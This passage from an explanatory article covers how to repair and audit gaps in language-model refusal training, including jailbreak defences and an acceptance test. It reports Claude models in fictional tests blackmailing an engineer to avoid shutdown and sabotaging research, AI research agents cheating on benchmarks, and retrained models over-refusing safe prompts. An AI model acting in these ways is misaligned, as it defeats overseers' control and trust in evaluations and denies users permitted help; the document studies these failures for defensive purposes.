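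Activating more safety features did not lead to more refusals, possibly because the test set included few of the rare situations that the targeted examples were for. A test set from the same collection as the ordinary data may have this problem. The model could then have learned to refuse some rare requests without changing the average refusal rate. To find out, the researchers would have had to report refusal rates separately for test prompts that activate the formerly missing features.

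The choice of layer may also matter. In a late layer of Gemma-2-9B, the features associated with harmful requests were mostly about the reply. If layer 30 of Qwen3-8B is similar, some of the targets may describe ways of replying, and new examples for them would not necessarily add new kinds of harmful request. The harmless examples may also have had most of the effect, by showing the model sensitive subjects it should discuss. Training a version on only the harmful half of the targeted data, with ordinary harmless examples, would help separate these explanations.

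Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between feature coverage and performance, but they tested instruction following, toxicity detection, reward modelling and behaviour steering. None of these tasks measures whether a model refuses harmful requests.

### Does filling one gap help elsewhere?

Some of the evidence on this comes from a different kind of failure. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude models using software tools sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to a gap in Anthropic's safety data, nearly all of which was ordinary chats without tools.

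The researchers first tried the obvious fix. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios built like the tests, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. They also tried responses with better explanations, and a set of conversations that looked nothing like the tests, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice.

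| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No added data | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good behaviour | About 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with the reasons explained | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same with more examples | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on scenarios resembling the tests improved test results but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best on an older version of those audits, using a small fraction of the data. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

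Besides being broader than the scenarios, the advice data differed in that Claude had rewritten every response to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how the model should behave and why. Without this rewriting, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. Good reasons in the responses therefore seem to matter at least as much as variety in the prompts. For a missed request type, this suggests writing refusals that explain the problem with the request instead of repeating one stock sentence, although Kutasov and colleagues did not test this on plain harmful requests.

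They consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak. Many missed request types may be narrow in this way. If the bookshop's assistant gives away endings only in Welsh, adding Welsh examples is a reasonable repair, and the examples don't need to improve its other behavior. But an auditor can't tell from one cluster whether the problem is narrow. The Welsh questions might be the only ones in the pool that reveal a weakness in every language the safety data left out.

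Anthropic's interpretability team also doubts that alignment training has wide effects. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had more success with targeted repairs. They had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten failures, including compliance with jailbreaks, in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method trained a model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. For jailbreaks, the benchmarks covered optimised strings, persona attacks and rewritten requests, and the best method closed 67% of the gap between the original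 model and a perfect score. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains persisted in multi-turn audits and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The hidden benchmark measured the same failure in a new form, while the audits used by Kutasov and colleagues covered misbehaviour in general. The agents also had to improve on several benchmarks at once, because the overall score was a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Training on a single kind of scenario doesn't impose this requirement. A repair can therefore work on other versions of the same failure, especially if the training data is varied, but do little for different failures.

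The effect of added training data also depends on what the model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that described different values, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models generalized to different values. The same added data may therefore generalize broadly in one model but only narrowly in another.

Training a model to refuse one type of request can make it refuse safe requests too. After López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on political persuasion, it refused other harmful requests, but also most of a set of safe prompts. An auditor who tested only harmful requests would have missed this problem and concluded that the training had generalized very well.

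### Training on the model's own replies

How developers train on the new examples may affect how widely the fix generalises to other prompts. In ordinary supervised training, the model learns to reproduce fixed answers. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports that this tends to make models memorise the surface form of the training prompts. In one case, it also lowered the score on the MATH-500 mathematics test by 28 points.

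Their alternative uses two copies of a model. The *teacher* stays fixed and sees a plain harmful request, which it refuses. The *student* sees the same request inside a jailbreak and writes a reply. For each token $y_t$ of that reply, the researchers compare the probabilities that the two copies give it:

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

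Here $x$ is the plain request, $\tilde{x}$ is the jailbreak version, and $y_{<t}$ is the reply so far. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.1, $\delta_t$ is about 2.1, and training makes the token less likely. If the student gives 0.2 and the teacher 0.8, $\delta_t$ is about −1.4, and training makes it more likely. The student gradually learns to reply as if the jailbreak weren't there.

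The researchers trained on 100 harmful requests and tested on 100 others. The method blocked nearly 99% of attacks, even when a separate attacker model was trained to defeat each defended model. It also reduced the rate at which models adopted a user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for training on fixed answers. It largely avoided losses in general ability.

This approach needs a version of each request that the model already refuses. For a gap caused by language, the teacher could receive the English version and the student the Welsh one. The teacher might then favour English replies unless it was also told to answer in Welsh. For a gap caused by subject, there may be no refused version, in which case somebody has to write the answers.

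### An acceptance test

A lower attack success rate on the prompts that revealed a gap is weak evidence that the gap has closed, because the model may have only learned to recognise those prompts or to refuse almost everything. An auditor could use the six checks below, and should set the pass marks before anyone retrains the model.

| Check | What the auditor does | Result that counts as failure |
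|---|---|---|
| Whole clusters held out | Splits the missed request type into smaller clusters, releases some for writing training data and tests on the rest | Refusals rise in the released clusters but stay well below the model's usual rate in the others |
| Paraphrases | Rewords the held-out requests in other styles and grammatical forms | Many requests are refused in one wording and answered in another |
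| Matched harmless prompts | Tests harmless prompts with the same subject, language and format | Over-refusal rises by more than an agreed margin, such as 5 points |
| Random-data control | Trains another copy on the same number of safety examples, not aimed at the gap | The control improves about as much as the targeted model |
| General ability | Compares scores on knowledge, mathematics and following instructions | The 95% interval for any score lies wholly below the original model's |
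| Fresh clustering | Repeats the search on the retrained model's hidden states | The held-out requests still have a low refusal rate as a group, or a new cluster with a low refusal rate appears |

Holding out whole clusters for testing is safer than splitting the prompts at random, which would put near-copies on both sides and let the model pass by remembering. If the bookshop's Welsh questions form smaller clusters about culprits, motives, final chapters and spy novels, the shop could write its new examples from the first two and test on the others. If the held-out clusters contain 60 harmful requests and refusals rise from 15 to 27, the repair has had an effect. But the new refusal rate is 45%, with a 95% interval from roughly 33% to 58%, far below the 85% the model manages elsewhere, so the repair fails this check. With 48 refusals, the interval would include 85% and the repair would pass.

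The auditor can also leave another missed request type out of the new data and check whether the model starts to refuse those requests anyway. If it does, the repair has helped beyond the types it covered. If it doesn't, the repair may still have worked for those types, but the omitted one will need its own examples.

**Paraphrases.** An average refusal rate can make a model look more reliable than it is, because an attacker needs only one wording that works. Suppose the auditor tests four wordings of every request and the model refuses each with a probability of 80%. If the four results were independent, the model would refuse all four wordings for only 41% of the requests. The auditor should report the share of requests refused in every wording along with the average. The test should also include grammatical forms missing from the new training data, since Klerings and colleagues found that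 refusal doesn't always carry over from one form to another.

Combining scores on harmful prompts and matched harmless ones is misleading, as the results from *Qwen-Scope* suggest. Suppose a repair for Welsh requests raises refusals of harmful ones from 25% to 80%, and refusals of matched harmless ones from 10% to 40%. Average accuracy rises from 57.5% to 70%, but the model now refuses 40% of the harmless Welsh requests. Refusals of general harmless prompts in English might not change, so testing only those could miss the problem. Han and colleagues used a matched set for a similar purpose when they trained models to mention safety hazards. Its harmless prompts came from the same domains as the hazardous ones, which revealed any model that had merely learned to refuse.

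The examples in the random-data control should match the targeted ones in number, length, source of the responses and share of harmless prompts. Otherwise any of these could explain a difference between the two models. If the targeted model refuses 48 of the 60 held-out requests and the control refuses 20, the choice of examples clearly mattered. If the control refuses 44, the difference is too small to attribute to the targeting. The gap may still have closed, but the auditor has little evidence that the absence of those particular examples caused the gap. Results also vary by chance between training runs, so it's better to train each version several times.

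**General ability.** The failure rule in the table comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner, who applied it to benchmarks of general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. A short test makes the rule easy to pass. With 200 questions, a drop from 75% to 65% would pass because the intervals, about 69–81% and 58–72%, overlap. With 2,000 questions, the same drop would fail. Passing also doesn't prove that the model lost nothing. One version of the paper's abstract says the methods preserve general capability, while the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), says "largely preserving". In *Qwen-Scope*, the targeted mixture scored 77.03 on school mathematics, compared with 79.00 without safety data and 73.71 with 8,000 ordinary safety examples. On the other four tests, it scored within about a third of a point of the ordinary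 mixture. The auditor should also test ability in the language or format of the gap, where new refusal data is most likely to do damage.

Fine-tuning changes the hidden states, so the old cluster centres no longer apply, and the auditor has to extract the states and cluster them again. The original cluster may disappear even if the gap remains, because its prompts may have scattered among harmless requests that the model answers rather than joined a large cluster of refused ones. To check, the auditor can find which new clusters contain the held-out requests and count how many of those requests the model refuses. If the gap has closed, their hidden states at the last prompt token should be closer to those of refused prompts than to those of answered ones. If the hidden states and the replies disagree, the auditor should rely on the replies.

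New gaps are easier to see if the auditor uses the same pool of prompts before and after retraining. Suppose the original model refused 170 of the 200 harmful requests in a cluster (85%), and the retrained model refuses only 130 (65%). Retraining has probably moved the gap to this cluster. This can happen when new examples replace old ones. For example, when Klerings and colleagues varied the grammar of their safety data, attacks phrased as commands became more successful.

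### Keeping the test honest

All six checks are easier to pass if the people or programs writing the training data can see the test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs by their AI agents, including building training data to imitate a benchmark and secretly using benchmark data. Some agents also resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The researchers kept the hidden benchmark in a part of the computer system that the agents couldn't reach.

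An honest team can also spoil the test by trying ten repairs and keeping the one with the best held-out result. That result will probably overstate how well the repair works, for the same reason that the worst-looking cluster in an audit usually looks worse than it is. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods and kept the multi-turn audits for the final test. An auditor can divide the held-out clusters in the same way, using some to choose a repair and testing it on the rest only once. If the repair fails that test, those clusters have become part of development, and the next attempt needs new ones.
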